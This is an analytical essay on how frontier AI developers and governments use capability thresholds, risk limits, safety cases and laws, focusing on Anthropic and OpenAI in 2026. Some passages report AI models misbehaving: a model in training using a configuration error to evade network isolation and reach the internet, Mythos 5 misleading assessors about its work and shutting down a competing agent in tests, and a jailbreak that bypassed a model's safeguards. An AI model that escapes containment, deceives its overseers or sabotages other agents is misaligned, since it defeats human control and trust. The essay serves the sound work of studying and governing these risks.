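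The government's letter did not detail its concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the government believed it knew of a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had reportedly found one. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, the classifier also blocked more legitimate programming requests than before.

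The release and the suspension both depended on how well the protections worked, which a capability threshold does not measure. The model's underlying ability was the same on 9 June, on 12 June and after its return. A threshold based on that ability would also have put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same side, although one had far more users and far stronger protections.

Anthropic thought the bypass was less serious than the government's response implied. In its tests, several less capable models produced the same results, so the technique did not give access to abilities unique to the new model. This argument relies on a moving baseline, where help that people can already get elsewhere counts for little. Whether or not the government accepted it, the two sides had no common scale for judging how serious the bypass was. Anthropic later wrote that there was no agreed framework for describing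 the severity of a jailbreak.

Anthropic has since begun to develop a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Quartz (2026), it would score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily others could discover it. A developer could use the scale to say in advance which kind of jailbreak would make it withdraw a model. But the scale can rate only jailbreaks that someone has found. A safety case also has to estimate the danger from unreported ones, so the developer must consider how hard people have looked for them.

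### Reviews at each stage

OpenAI responded to its own incidents with the staged reviews it described in November. It reviews a model before internal use and again before release, each time evaluating whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

During research, OpenAI now trains frontier models on virtual machines in a computing cluster cut off from the internet, and it restricts what a model may do inside its sandbox. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out or to contact agents they should be isolated from. The rules loosen once employees start using a model for practical work, because they may connect it to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. OpenAI can also stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

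This process covers all three things that capability thresholds miss. Bad behaviour can stop a model at any review, as it stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before release. The research stage includes harm during testing, and safeguards are evaluated separately. Capability is still important, but it is one input among several.

The process depends on OpenAI judging its safeguards correctly, and one of them failed soon after the company introduced it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI had added network isolation by 18 August. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get around that isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The incident seems to give more reason to use several layers of protection than to trust any single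 estimate of a safeguard's strength, since OpenAI caught the model after one layer failed.

OpenAI also hasn't published a standard for "sufficient", but it will get some outside scrutiny. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce, another independent evaluator, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi welcomed the arrangement but noted that it gives evaluators less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

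### A limit on risk itself

A developer could estimate the risk and compare it with a limit, instead of adding a separate check for each thing a capability threshold leaves out. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung) considers this the better approach in principle. People care about capabilities because of the harm they might lead to, and this approach sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself.

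A risk limit also lets a company compare different dangers. Suppose its biological threshold lets through models that add an expected 50 deaths a year, while its cyber threshold allows an expected one death a year. The company is then probably spending too much on the smaller danger. It can see this if it expresses both thresholds as expected deaths, but not if they only describe what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would provide this benefit even without a limit.

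A company that estimates a risk and then decides whether to accept it has a strong incentive to accept it. Setting a risk limit in advance commits the company to act if the estimate is too high, but also tempts it to lower the estimate by choosing favourable assumptions. A risk limit also leaves the company free to choose its safeguards, so a regulator wouldn't have to write today's protections into law and revise them as the technology changed.

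Other industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protections until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

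Two limits would suit AI better than one, because an error in the estimate would matter less. A small error can turn a release into a refusal when there is a single limit, but with two, an error near the lower limit changes only how much safety work the company does. A large error could still move a model across the whole middle range, which in the nuclear example is a factor of a hundred.

Despite these advantages, Koessler and colleagues advised companies in 2024 not to let risk estimates determine releases, but to use them to set capability thresholds. A company first defines the risk it will accept and models how a capability could lead to harm. It then works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down. That level becomes the threshold, and the company relies mainly on it when deciding about a particular model. US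 nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to decide which general requirements plants must meet.

This procedure can loosen a threshold as well as tighten it. Koessler and colleagues thought companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, not how likely that was. A company that ignores likelihood may restrict a model even if attackers can't access it or society has good defences against an attack.

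### How precise are the estimates?

Risk modellers usually break a harm into factors they can estimate separately. For a weapons attack, these might be how many people try each year, what share of them get past the model's safeguards, how much the model raises each person's chance of success, and how many people a successful attack would kill. Multiplying these factors gives the expected number of deaths a year that the model adds.

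Uncertainty about the factors also multiplies, although independent errors partly cancel out. If each of *n* independent factors could be *k* times too high or too low, the product could be off by roughly *k* to the power of √*n*. (This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.) With four factors, the exponent is 2. The table applies this to a best guess of 10 deaths a year.

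| Each factor could be too high or too low by a multiple of | The result could be wrong by a multiple of | Plausible range of deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 to 40 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.1 to 90 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 to 1,000 |

A limit of 30 deaths a year lies inside all three ranges, so none of these estimates would settle whether to release the model. If the errors have a common cause, such as analysts who underestimate attackers in every respect, the ranges are even wider. With a multiple of 3, four errors in the same direction would make the result wrong by a factor of 81. But an estimate doesn't have to be precise if the answer is far from the limit. In the middle row, the company could safely conclude that the risk was below a limit of 1,000 deaths a year.

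A capability threshold doesn't remove this uncertainty, because setting one requires guesses about attackers. But the company makes those guesses before it has a finished product to sell, and each release is then easier to decide. The guesses do go out of date, though, and the company can't tell from a model's test results when this has happened.

The advice from 2024 still holds. Since then, assessors have mainly broadened the evidence they consider rather than made their estimates more precise. In early 2026, for example, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the danger from misaligned AI agents working inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a fixed period instead of a particular release, so it includes risks that a release decision would miss. Companies have been slower to state how much risk they will accept.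 SaferAI found in December 2025 that none of twelve companies had published a tolerance that combined probability with severity. Without one, companies can't follow the first step of the procedure, let alone rely on the last.

### Anthropic's August Risk Report

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in publishing assessments of risk. It piloted the method in 2025, and an internal "Stress-Testing Team" and METR both reviewed the pilot with access to the text that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It published a full report in February 2026 and a second, 186-page report on 14 August. The August report covers the period to 15 July and includes an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A rule that applied only at release would not have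 required Anthropic to assess that model.

The report uses words to rate the risks from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for non-novel weapons, though not above "low". According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its "low" rating for automated research because models had become too capable for its best task-based tests.

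Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) shows how the method combines different kinds of evidence. Its section on sabotage by a model describes what the models can do, then argues that dangerous goals were unlikely to begin with and that tests before deployment had found none. The first claim rests on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a coherently or subtly misaligned model. The section then considers the safeguards and each pathway by which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe.

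A hypothetical example shows why a model's capability, its likelihood of attempting harm and its safeguards should be considered together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can sabotage a company's research in a particular way. If it can, there is a 2% chance that it will try, and if it tries, a 10% chance that the safeguards won't stop it. The risk from that pathway is 0.1% (0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1). If the company then discovers that the relevant safeguard was switched off, the estimated risk rises to 1%, although the model hasn't changed. The chance that the safeguards fail also depends on the model itself. A model capable enough to attempt sabotage may be better than average at avoiding detection, and if its chance of getting past the safeguards is 50%, the risk with working safeguards is 0.5%.

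Anthropic does not reduce its assessment to one number like this. It weighs the evidence on each pathway and states a conclusion in words, so it can use evidence that nobody could honestly put a probability on. For example, ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that, in controlled tests under extreme conditions, Mythos 5 misled assessors about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent that shared its workspace. This behaviour contributed to the higher misalignment rating. It is clearly relevant to whether the model might sabotage something important, but it doesn't show how often the model would do so.

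Readers can't tell how much risk a rating of "low" allows. One person may take it to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance and another 1 in 50. Verbal ratings also can't be added up, so three ratings of "low" don't show whether the total risk is low. If each of three independent threats has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 6% (1 − 0.98³), and someone might reasonably accept the 2% but not the 6%.

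### What the August report found out about its predecessor

The most informative part of the August report describes a safeguard failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 vetted contractors had 133 million conversations there. A setting meant only for Anthropic's staff had turned off both the blocking and the record-keeping, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Separately, in April, several contractors obtained an access key for models including Mythos Preview, which ran without those classifiers for about two weeks.

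Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search all the conversations from the affected period. It flagged 1,197 conversations, or about one in 111,000. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. The company examined 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. It acknowledged that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems existed.

The method succeeded in one respect, because the gap affected the risk rating. It could not have affected a finding about a capability threshold, since the models' capabilities had not changed. But the gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report, which did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. A risk estimate can include every safeguard and still be too low if the analysts don't know that one is off. Analysts have more chances to miss something like this in a risk estimate than in an inability argument.

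### METR's review

METR reviewed only the sections on automated research. It accepted the conclusion of both reports but not Anthropic's argument for it. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR called the support for the February conclusion inadequate, and it questioned the method again in August, as thezvi noted.

METR's agreement is more reassuring about the models of that summer than about the reports, because a reviewer with private information and its own tests can be confident of a conclusion that the published argument doesn't establish. A safety case is supposed to persuade by its argument. If outsiders have to trust METR's judgement instead, the quality of the decision depends on who the reviewer is and how much the reviewer is allowed to see.

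No comparable outside review by METR covers the weapons and misalignment ratings. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess the report's honesty. Its assessment was that the report was mostly candid, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic accepted the criticism and published it. This is a useful check for errors but weak evidence of safety, because Mythos 5 is one of the models under assessment. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* found the August report moderately positive overall, provided that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst of what it knew.

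### Do safety cases act too late?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, doubts that better assessments before release would be enough. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a proposal that would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control before deploying it. If the auditors weren't convinced, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

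Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should slow down earlier, because the brakes may not work as well as expected. Westover illustrates this with an imaginary magic box that detects whether deploying a model would directly cause harm. Relying on the box alone would still be a mistake, because a company may have discovered how to build a dangerous model without deploying it, and a state could steal the method.

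Waiting also makes cooperation harder. Rivals have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop later, but they can see the sacrifice it makes by slowing down now. If everyone waits until models are obviously dangerous, governments may have too little time to reach an agreement.

Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let companies continue. Westover thinks companies would probably carry on much as before, but with official approval. Auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, or hold a model back for too long.

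As a stopgap, Westover would prefer simpler limits on AI research. A government could forbid companies from using models less than six months old for that research, or cap the computing power they spend on it. An inspector could check compliance with either rule without having to judge whether a company's safety argument was sound.

Requiring developers to make the argument earlier would answer part of the objection about timing. The guidelines that OpenAI proposed in September would do this for training, and its staged reviews add a check before internal use. A developer can also set alerts well below the danger level so that it slows down before reaching it. These measures protect the research itself from theft only if the safety case treats theft as a pathway to harm. Westover admits that weak security doesn't clearly justify a pause today, since more capable models might help companies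 secure their systems.

The best reply to the objection that safety cases rest on judgement is that they put the judgement in writing, so others can challenge it. METR could reject Anthropic's February argument because Anthropic had written it down. A six-month delay also rests on a judgement, that six months is about right, and it applies equally to careful and reckless companies. And if nobody can make a convincing safety case for a dangerous model, as Westover believes, then a rule requiring one should prevent the model's release.

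It would do so only if someone enforced it. METR's criticism of the February report appeared in May, after Anthropic had released the model, and METR had no power to delay the release. That supports Westover's prediction that companies will continue based on weak arguments, though it also shows that a competent reviewer can recognise a weak argument. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a company will sometimes stop voluntarily, but one such decision is little evidence of what would happen under greater pressure to release.

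### The same objection to thresholds

Much of Westover's criticism also applies to capability thresholds. A threshold that matters only at release comes too late to prevent harm during training or testing. Even thresholds that apply earlier don't cover stolen research, because testers can measure a finished model but not a stolen training method.

An if-then commitment is a promise to stop later, so the doubt about such promises applies to it. It requires little of a company today, which by Westover's reasoning makes it poor evidence of the company's intentions.

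Westover also worries that companies would avoid external releases and risky tests if the results could force them to stop, so the public would know less about what models can do. A company bound by thresholds has the same incentive, though it is weaker where the developer has the burden of proof.

Thresholds are less open than general risk assessments to the charge of unprincipled judgement, at least for models well below the threshold. If a model fails even the easy versions of a dangerous task, a reviewer doesn't need to estimate its intentions, the number of attackers or the strength of a filter to conclude that it can't do the difficult version. This advantage shrinks as models improve, because once a model passes the easy tests, the developer has to argue from expert opinion, staff surveys and forecasts, much as it would in a general risk assessment.

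## Do thresholds bind the developers that set them?

When a company publishes a capability threshold, it promises to take certain actions once a model reaches it. But the same company runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the policy. Anthropic, which has been making such promises longer than any other major developer, withdrew some of them in 2026 and changed the wording of two thresholds.

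### Promising in advance

By the time a company finishes training a model, it has spent a great deal of money, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to release something similar. Everyone involved has a reason to believe the model is safe enough. A company can protect itself against this pressure by setting its safety standard years earlier, before any product has to meet it. Staff who want to delay a release can then point to the company's own rule.

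An early promise also gives engineers a deadline. Suppose a set of filters takes a year to build, and the company learns only six months before release that its model will need them. It then has to delay the release by six months or go ahead without the filters. If it had promised them in advance, it would have had a reason to start sooner. Anthropic wanted its policy to be this kind of "forcing function" by making safeguards a condition of training and launching new models.

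A published promise also lets outsiders compare what a company does with what it said it would do. Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy its policy, and that if a model crossed a threshold, it could use this as evidence to persuade governments to act. It expected some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states, to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone.

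In February 2026 Anthropic judged that the plan had partly worked. It had built increasingly accurate classifiers to meet its ASL-3 standard for weapons risks and put them into use in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies had added their own classifiers. Governments in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such frameworks.

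The classifiers are the best of this evidence. In October 2024, Anthropic's policy already required a standard of protection that the company could not yet meet, and the classifiers were still in development. Anthropic had them running seven months later. It might have built them anyway, but the public requirement probably helped. The spread of frameworks is weaker evidence, because a company can publish a framework without building any new safeguards.

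Anthropic also loosened its requirements shortly before it had to meet them. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define tests for the next safety level before it developed a model at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 standard, it decided that the standard need not protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters. That may well be correct, but because Anthropic changed the requirement in the month it fell due, outsiders have little reason to think the requirement was constraining it.

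### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. As GovAI explains, this implied that the company would pause if it couldn't build adequate safeguards in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment.

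The new version also moved some demanding requirements from Anthropic's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. One was Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND that is meant to protect model weights from theft by states. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds without explaining why.

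Anthropic stopped defining future safety levels as fixed lists of controls because it found that approach too rigid. It now recommends that a developer whose model reaches a threshold make a "strong argument" that particular people, or the model itself, will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promised to publish regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding.

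Anthropic deleted one threshold that its models were close to reaching. It had promised to write an "affirmative case" about misaligned models once a model could replace an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below this threshold. Two weeks later, it removed both the threshold and the promise. Its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and its later Risk Reports cover much of what the affirmative case would have covered, but reaching that level of ability no longer triggered any duty.

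Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its test results had been too ambiguous to persuade others to act, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Some of the stronger protections might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited RAND's view that Security Level 5, the highest, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

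Under the old policy, a company that couldn't build the protections was supposed to stop, so being unable to build them doesn't by itself justify dropping the promise. The case for the rewrite therefore depends on Anthropic's argument that if a careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it partly by arguing that hard commitments distort the evidence. As GovAI summarises the reasoning, reaching one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. The public could then be misled about the risk.

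The cost of crossing a threshold can influence whether a developer decides its model has crossed it, even if nobody lies. Suppose a team thinks there is an even chance that its model is above a threshold. If saying so means adding a $10 million filter, the team can say so and move on. If it means six months without a new product, at a cost of $1 billion, someone will suggest more tests or a different reading of the threshold, and the suggestion will sound reasonable. Because thresholds for extreme capabilities are usually vague and the evidence mixed, the team can nearly always find a reading that avoids the pause.

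Anthropic's decisions fit this argument. It applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them, and it had the means to implement them. In November 2026 it declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. By then, such a declaration no longer automatically stopped any training or release.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is evidence that thresholds can bind. A Critical designation required strong safeguards even during development, yet OpenAI made the designation within 25 days of first suspecting it might apply. But OpenAI began to release Astra the same month, so the designation did not require a long pause. Neither company has shown how it would behave if it expected to have to stop for a year.

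The incentive is real, but Karnofsky's remedy isn't the only one. People are tempted to deny that a rule applies to them whenever following it would be burdensome. Governments face this problem with tax, and they keep tax compulsory and audit returns. An AI company could likewise keep the hard commitment and let an outside body decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. No well-established organisations could do this when Anthropic rewrote its policy, though METR's reviews have since shown that an outsider can do part of it. After criticising the evidence in Anthropic's February report, METR expected the company to revise the public version.

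Removing the consequences also makes a declaration less useful. If a company must pause when it reaches a threshold, governments can infer from its announcement that it takes the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. If the company loses no money by making the announcement, it can do so more readily, but governments can also ignore it more easily.

### A broken promise?

Some people lost trust in Anthropic after the rewrite, complaining that the company had let its commitment to pause appear more binding than it was. Karnofsky acknowledged that the biggest change in the new version was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Some critics argued that the commitments had been stronger than he now suggested.

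A footnote in the old policy did allow Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. This supports the company's claim that the promise was always conditional, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Many people understood the promise to be binding and, as GovAI notes, Anthropic failed to correct them, so the company gained credit for a stronger promise than it had made.

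GovAI's first reaction was rather negative, and it still thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing such a model would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. Now Anthropic can admit to an unacceptable risk in a Risk Report and justify the release there, which would probably cause less alarm. GovAI also feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments and cite Anthropic as their excuse, without publishing Risk Reports of their own.

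After comparing the alternatives, GovAI became more positive about Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could also have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. GovAI preferred what Anthropic did, which was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its decisions. GovAI was less troubled by the loss of the promise because it had already thought a pause unlikely.

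That preference is reasonable if Anthropic would never have paused. If there was even a modest chance it would have, it gave up something valuable, because a pause by a leading developer might have pushed governments to act. GovAI itself makes this point. It also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

By 2 April, less than six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had completed two of those goals. It had launched its "moonshot" security research by selecting and starting work on two projects, and it had written an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both steps are useful, but a company can complete them without making any model safer. Anthropic replaced the security goal with more detailed ones. Because it sets its own goals and grades its own progress, outsiders can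 more easily check whether it met a goal than whether the goal was demanding enough.

### Two thresholds with new wording

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report defined two thresholds differently from the February policy. Anthropic had revised the definitions in April and described the revision as a clarification. A clarification makes it easier to tell which models are above the threshold. If the new wording also excludes models that the old wording covered, the company has raised the threshold.

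| Threshold | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel weapons: the model's help | Significantly helps threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Replaces scarce specialists for a well-resourced team |
| Novel weapons: the harm | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Automated AI research | A model could fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one | AI could replace all the company's researchers, or progress doubles against two baselines and seems likely to accelerate further |

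The new threshold for novel weapons covers smaller catastrophes than the February one, but it requires much more of the model. In February, a model met the threshold if it gave a team significant help towards a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Now it must be able to fully replace a specialist, though the weapon need only be about as harmful as COVID-19. A model that significantly helps a team towards a far worse weapon, but can't replace a specialist, therefore no longer meets the threshold. The new wording is also clearer about the kind of help that counts.

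The change is hard to judge because Anthropic adopted the new wording on 26 May 2026, fourteen days before it released Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that this model could give well-resourced groups significant help without crossing the new threshold. The February threshold described similar help. Whether Mythos 5 would have crossed it depends on whether the weapons in question could have been far more destructive than COVID-19, which the published conclusion doesn't settle. In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic again reported that its models might give significant help to relevant threat actors without meeting the new threshold.

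Anthropic said it revised the wording to "better track the threat model of concern". A shortage of specialists may be the main obstacle to such weapons. thezvi accepted this as the primary scenario but worried about considering only that scenario. A model might instead help a team that already has a specialist work faster or avoid mistakes, and the new threshold would not cover this.

Anthropic also had less to gain from raising this threshold than the timing suggests. If a model had crossed it, the company would have had to extend protections like ASL-3 to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to harm and advise policymakers. It would not have had to pause, but it would have had to discuss whether it met its own recommendation for the industry at that level, which probably includes Security Level 4.

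The threshold for automated research changed twice. The February wording could mean either that AI doubled the rate of progress or that it doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that it meant the rate of progress. This clarified the threshold, but it also ruled out the reading under which the threshold would have been much lower. Anthropic's employees later reported productivity gains many times greater than a doubling.

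The April version compared the rate of progress only with what Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI. In July the company added a comparison with the fastest extended progress it had seen before AI made significant contributions. The table applies the three versions to hypothetical cases. In each case, the earlier pace is set to 1 and assumed to be both the average pace from 2018 to 2024 and the fastest extended pace without AI.

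| Case | Pace without AI | Actual pace | February | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 0.6 | 1.2 | Not met | Met | Not met |
| AI doubles a steady pace | 1 | 2 | Met | Met | Met |
| More computing power also speeds progress | 1.4 | 2.2 | Unclear | Not met | Not met |

The first case is the one Anthropic wanted to exclude in July, and its reason was coherent, since the threshold is meant to detect accelerating progress. But whatever its reasons, Anthropic raised the threshold, because every change from the April version made it harder to meet. The July version adds a second comparison and requires further acceleration to seem likely, not just possible. Any company that meets the July threshold by accelerating also meets the April one, but the reverse isn't true.

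Anthropic raised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date that the August Risk Report applies to. METR later thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. But the company declared in November that it had met the higher threshold, so if it made the change to avoid a declaration, it delayed one by only four months. A company determined never to cross the threshold could have raised it again.

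thezvi no longer takes such policies literally. He expects a laboratory to change a threshold, or find some other way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects a laboratory to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. On that view, thresholds still influence companies, but mostly by telling them what to worry about. He would rather companies honoured a threshold even when they thought a crossing shouldn't count, because they will always be tempted to think so just before a release.

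Companies need some way to correct a bad threshold. If they could never relax one, they would be reluctant to set a strict one, as thezvi also accepts. The difficulty is that Anthropic can make a correction very quickly. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect but doesn't have to give advance notice. It could remove much of the suspicion about a change by judging its next model under both the old and new wording and publishing both results. If the model crossed only the old threshold, readers could decide whether the change was justified.

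### When rivals don't comply

Anthropic's policies have always made some allowance for reckless competitors. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the 2024 version was much broader, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised that it would then press the US government to regulate.

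Anthropic's previous policy began with strong safeguards and allowed the company to weaken them if its rivals had none. The 2026 policy begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The two approaches might lead to the same result if companies had perfect information, but they know little about each other's safeguards, so the starting point often determines which safeguards a company ends up with. If two developers each wait for proof that the other is careful, and neither can get it, both will keep the weaker protections.

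Anthropic sets out these conditions for "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automated research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
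| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These clauses could soon apply after Anthropic's November declaration, but the promises to delay would still be hard to trigger. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no rival is close behind. A single competitor that keeps its safeguards secret could also prevent Anthropic from concluding that every competitor has strong ones. Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but the decision would be its own.

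OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows it to relax its requirements in response to a rival. Its conditions are stricter in one respect, because OpenAI must still keep stronger protections than the rival. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, and by November the company had added safety reviews before internal use and release. In a rewrite, OpenAI could strengthen the clause on rivals or loosen it, as Anthropic did in 2024.

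### What the law adds

Unlike a voluntary policy, a law can penalise a company for breaking its promise. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks, and the state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow them. That maximum is small compared with the cost of delaying a major release. Developers can still change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

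New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice must define measurable tiers of risk, normally based on capabilities. At least one tier must be above the level their model has reached.

None of these rules sets the level of capability at which a company must act. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it leaves each developer to decide how capable a model must be to pose a risk of one. A company that sets its threshold too high can still comply fully, and so can one that raises its threshold and explains why.

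These laws also don't necessarily enforce the best-known policies. GovAI points out that Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, so a company could break a promise in such a policy without violating the framework that the law enforces.

Both companies have asked governments to do more. In a legislative proposal from June, Anthropic (2026) said frontier developers should test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, and answer to an agency with the authority to act on the results. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the government should have the power to stop or discourage releases that carry a significant catastrophic risk, but that its authority should not be too broad. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic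 governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards.

This answers one of GovAI's criticisms of the February rewrite. GovAI argued that if Anthropic can't keep its promises because rivals won't make the same ones, it should push much harder for laws that apply to everyone.

### Amodei's essay of 30 November

Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mathur reports that he announced Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to better protect its model weights and improve the alignment of its models. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its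 internal systems.

Anthropic paused some of its work nine months after withdrawing its implied promise to do so. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a hard commitment. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and the standard it had to meet before resuming. Amodei considered six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up about half of a three-month lead.

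Amodei also proposed that the law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model in research to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, with an exception for safety and security work, and may extend it later. The proposed legal wait is four to six times as long, which gives some idea of how much competition limits Anthropic's voluntary commitments.

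Amodei argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, because one company that ignored safety standards could put the public at risk even if most others followed them. His proposals include a ban on training or deploying models that cross specified capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block internal training and use as well as commercial release.

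How well such a ban worked would depend heavily on who set the thresholds. If companies set their own, the law would have stronger penalties than SB 53 but the same weakness, because a developer could still raise a threshold as its model approached it. If an agency set the thresholds, it would face the same ambiguous evidence that Anthropic did, and it might take longer to correct a mistake. But a company that wanted to change a threshold two weeks before a release would have to persuade the agency first.
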